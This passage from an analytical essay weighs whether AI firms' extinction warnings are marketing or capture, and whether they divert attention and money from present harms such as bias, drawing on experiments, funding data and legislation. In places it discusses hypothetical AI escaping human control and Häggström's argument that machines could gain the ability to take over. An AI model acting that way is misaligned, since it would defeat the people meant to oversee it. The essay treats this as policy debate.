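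If the warning was an attempt at capture, officials should have been frightened and then adopted rules that suited Anthropic. They were frightened, and Ingram mentions in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that the Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called bankers to an emergency meeting about it. PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk* observed, from a public relations viewpoint, that restricted access makes a product seem important but also attracts regulators. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government used export controls to force both new models offline for nearly three weeks. The White House had flagged a security vulnerability, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was.

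This dispute is awkward for Anthropic because, after months of warning about its own models, the company objected when the government acted on a danger that Anthropic had not chosen to announce. Whether that was hypocritical depends on how serious the vulnerability was. But the outcome is strong evidence against regulatory capture, at least as a description of what the warnings achieved. The government decided which models could stay on sale, much as Altman had requested in 2023, and the products it took off the market belonged to a leading company. However, the intervention was brief, and Anthropic may still help write any lasting rules that follow.

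### People who warn without a product

In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that they and other researchers were warning about smarter-than-human AI years before today's AI companies existed. They spoke to Altman and Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI. Weiss-Blatt had already argued in 2023 that for people like Yudkowsky, panic is itself the product, because it brings in donations and attention. She also noted that Musk's foundation supplied 3.5 million of the Future of Life Institute's 4 million euros in 2021. Musk signed the institute's pause letter and announced his own AI company four months later.

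Her point about money is fair, and it shows that a non-profit isn't automatically disinterested. But an organisation that raises money to stop AI has a different interest from a company that raises money to build it, since Yudkowsky's donors gain nothing when Anthropic sells more subscriptions.

Geoffrey Hinton's warnings are even harder to explain as advertising. He left Google to speak out, and he supported SB 1047, which the company opposed. He has repeatedly said in public that nobody yet knows how to control an AI more intelligent than people.

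Some employees have also said things that no marketing department would approve. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months and said that neither company was acting responsibly. *It's time to shut it down* (Lovely, 2026) quotes him as writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic's head of alignment science, who still works there, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance of this within a decade at over 10 percent. Within two days, senators of both parties demanded new rules. Axios wrote that the laboratories were in "full panic" and feared losing control of the politics altogether.

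None of this shows that Hinton or Coxon is right. A company can quote an independent scientist in its sales pitch, so even a disinterested warning may end up as advertising. But the reply does show that we can't infer from the companies' motives that their products are safe. Ingram compares Anthropic to a boy who cries wolf while selling shares in "Wolf Inc.", and notes that in the fable the wolf eventually comes. Sincere alarm can be mistaken too. In 1995, people compared the release of SATAN, a program that scans networks for weaknesses, to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses. The disaster never came, which is why Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, brought up the example in April.

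Access to the models would settle the matter. Marcus made this point in April by quoting another friend, who said that outsiders cannot separate real concern from fear used as marketing. The friend concluded that governments have to oversee what companies release. Someone who thinks Mythos was mostly hype and someone who was terrified by it can both accept that conclusion.

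## Whether talk of future catastrophe draws attention from present harms

In PROKLA, Geuter writes that AI shifts public debate because people who expect a machine to solve a problem neglect the solutions they already have. This is Geuter's closest published argument to what critics of doom rhetoric claim, which is that people who fear a future machine neglect the harm that today's machines do. Geuter's argument is about promises rather than warnings, so the critics' claim needs different evidence, which Geuter doesn't offer.

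### Waiting for a machine to solve it

Geuter starts by distinguishing an invention from an innovation. The assembly line was an invention, and the innovation was how it changed factory work and who held power there. In an empty innovation, organisations adopt an invention more or less at the same time, but no such change follows. According to Geuter, they did this with blockchains a few years ago. Before that, everyone wanted to be "agile", and even public authorities took up Scrum, a method by which software teams manage themselves. A pointless workshop with sticky notes takes up an afternoon, but he argues that empty innovation does more damage because it ties up resources and blocks solutions we already know.

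Climate policy is his main example of AI as a "meta-innovation" that permits us not to act today. He writes that Microsoft gave up its goal of carbon neutrality by 2030 because AI needed so much energy. But the Bloomberg headline he cites says only that the company's push into AI "imperils" its climate goal, and that its emissions had jumped by 30 percent. Schmidt's advice to bet on AI because we will miss the climate targets anyway fits the argument much better, since he openly gives the reason for waiting. But Schmidt no longer ran Google when he said this, and Geuter names no government that postponed a climate measure in the hope that AI would help.

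Geuter writes that ministries and care providers are already putting large sums into AI experiments in nursing because they believe the care system cannot survive without AI. He finds this absurd, since the system is short of money as well as staff. He gives no figures, so we cannot tell how many nurses the money would have paid for.

Geuter's argument concerns promises of rescue, which give people a reason to wait. Warnings of extinction are meant to make people hurry, so a critic who extends the argument to them must also claim that people have limited attention or money for AI's problems, that the warnings take a larger share of it, and that this share comes from present harms rather than some unrelated subject. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, consider one way a warning could also justify delay. Lawmakers could write rules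 that burden companies only once AI reaches some future level of ability. They found little sign that politicians were doing this.

Some writers do combine the promise with the warning. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse describe a "tempting plan" to align superintelligent AI with human goals and then rely on it to solve our other problems. Such a plan makes the danger of AI the main problem to work on now and leaves the rest to AI. This comes closer to Geuter's meta-innovation than anything in the pause letter, but MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that some problems will arrive before a superintelligence can help. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, object that their analysis never mentions the environmental damage from AI's energy use. Hassabis, who signed the extinction statement,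 told the Guardian in 2025 that AI's benefits, even for the climate alone, would far outweigh the energy it uses.

### Who takes the blame

In *Artificial Saviors*, tante describes AI systems as "useful puppets" that do their masters' bidding without visible wires, which lets the organisations that chose to use them avoid blame. Besides Google's photo labels, he mentions cameras that misread Asian faces as blinking and automated beauty judges that marked down dark skin. Crime-prediction software targeted Black people twice as often as white people.

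A story about an AI that escapes human control could also draw attention away from those organisations, and in *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) offer some evidence that it does. They searched two academic databases for work on existential risk from AI and narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers. Almost none of the papers discussed who owns AI, what infrastructure it needs or how politics shapes it. Most treated AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities keep growing. One exception compared an AI beyond human control to the corporate market, which the paper's author thinks already manipulates people better than any human could.

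The review supports Geuter's point about academic writing, although it acknowledges that critics seem to publish in other journals. Public warnings are often more specific about who is responsible. The pause letter asked for liability for harm caused by AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares refer to AI's builders in the title of their book. A warning can therefore protect the companies from blame or assign blame to them, depending on who gives it.

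### What people worry about

The claim that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms can refer to public concern, research money or legislative time. Voters might keep worrying about their jobs while foundations spend heavily on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A survey of voters therefore can't show whether foundations or parliaments have been distracted.

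In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk reduces public concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about existential risk. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

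As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings for participants who read about existential risk.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
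|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and only the rise of 0.18 remains statistically significant after a correction for that number. The fall of 0.42, the only result that favours the critics, narrowly misses the usual threshold. It did not recur in the third study, which had 4,800 participants, but that study was not an exact repeat because participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The paper's title is therefore slightly stronger than its data justify, but the data are still evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. Participants consistently thought AI more likely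 to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

Participants can also give both extinction and discrimination a nine out of ten, whereas a newspaper editor has limited space on the front page. Reading five headlines once is also not equivalent to following months of coverage. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals that doesn't settle whether such discussion diverts funding and regulatory attention.

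Talk of extinction may be a poor way to hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people avoid thinking about their own death and find little in extinction stories that relates to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who want action on AI have a practical reason to talk about present harms, even if they fear extinction most.

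### Where the money goes

The critics have a better case on research money. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, directed $336 million to AI safety research. The foundation grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Loi and colleagues also examined job advertisements at OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2025. They accepted the companies' work on chemical, biological and nuclear threats as justified, but otherwise saw substantial resources going to speculative scenarios and fewer research posts on AI's effects on society.

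Their figure for Open Philanthropy comes from a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, and they say they inspected the advertisements qualitatively. Even if both findings are accurate, they show what these organisations prefer to fund, not that anyone took money from work on present harms. Without its interest in AI safety, Open Philanthropy might have spent the money on something unrelated to AI. In November 2023, half a year after the extinction statement, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

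In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who says his heart is on the side of AI safety, describes the dispute in terms of funding. If the total for AI safety and AI ethics is fixed, then ethics, which deals mostly with present harms, loses a dollar for every dollar that safety gains. But if alarm about AI makes the total grow by more than safety funding does, ethics gains as well.

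Bareis and colleagues assume that C is fixed. They write that any resources spent on one future "inevitably" come from another future or from a present problem. This is true of the world's money as a whole, but the money that goes to AI safety need not come from AI ethics. Häggström calls the question empirical and still unanswered. He cites early evidence that AI ethics gained attention and resources during the rest of 2023, after the two public appeals, but warns that many other things happened that year. ChatGPT alone could have brought more attention and resources to both fields, and AI ethics might have grown faster without the competition.

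Loi and colleagues reply that the two fields could help each other in theory, but not while longtermists treat extinction as categorically more important than anything happening now. A funder who reasons like that will put the next dollar into preventing extinction. This is a good argument about such donors, but it has little bearing on a government research agency that has to answer to many interests.

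### What legislators do

In 2022, a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues call this a direct channel of influence and cite it to support their claim about legislative time. But the placement shows only that the foundation had access. To show distraction, they would have to name a bill on present harms that Heinrich dropped or delayed.

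Bareis and colleagues report that critics of California's SB 1047 similarly accused it of steering the American debate towards speculative threats. They also say that the ties between Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance moved existential risk to the centre of US policy. This claim is strange, at least about Andreessen, because his firm has helped fund the campaign against strict AI laws.

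California's record supports the view that talk of catastrophe does not draw attention from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues note that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophes, but signed several bills about deepfakes and other fake content. One of his reasons for the veto was that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the largest ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, but anyone can check these examples. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending its provisions on both present harms and catastrophic risks. This supports Häggström's view that people who want to speed up AI are the common opponent of AI ethics and AI safety.

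The critics have a better example in Britain. Swoboda and colleagues concede that the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held in November 2023, emphasised existential risk. They compare it to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of local problems such as air pollution. The comparison is limited, because the same few companies sell AI systems worldwide, so a biased product is an international problem too. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, said a few months later that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, although it did not rule catastrophe out.

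Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but they allow for some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried about discrimination might want companies to remove biased material from their training data, which may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

### How large the danger is

Häggström argues that even if the warnings take time and money from work on present harms, the complaint still depends on whether the future danger is real. Meredith Whittaker has dismissed existential risk as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and Häggström agrees that if she is right, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere. But if the danger is real, he argues, work on it is critical and the calls to stop talking about it are misguided.

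Häggström thinks that engineers can build machines far better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world, and that they may do so soon. He argues that such machines may have goals that conflict with human welfare unless people take great care, but admits that nobody has proved this.

Loi and colleagues distrust this kind of reasoning, especially when longtermists multiply even a 1 percent chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people. Häggström now prefers to leave future people out of public debate, and his argument works without them, since 1 percent of the eight billion people alive today is 80 million. But Loi and colleagues also object that such probabilities are personal judgements about an event without precedent. That objection applies to the 80 million figure too, though it applies equally to an estimate that the risk is zero.

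Loi and colleagues also argue that human rights violations can weaken democracies, which may then be unable to cooperate against a common threat. If so, some work on present harms also protects against catastrophe, and even someone who cares only about extinction should take the argument seriously. They say the idea needs more research.

Häggström's argument also has a gap, because a large danger justifies only the work and warnings that help to reduce it. If a company's warning sells subscriptions but makes nobody safer, the time officials spend on it is wasted even if the danger is real.

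Geuter complained that, on the climate and nursing, people wait for AI although they already know what to do. Alignment research is different. Häggström concedes that nobody has presented a convincing plan for alignment, so the researchers aren't avoiding a known answer. Some present harms are much closer to Geuter's examples. A police force, for instance, can stop using biased predictions without taking researchers or money away from alignment work.
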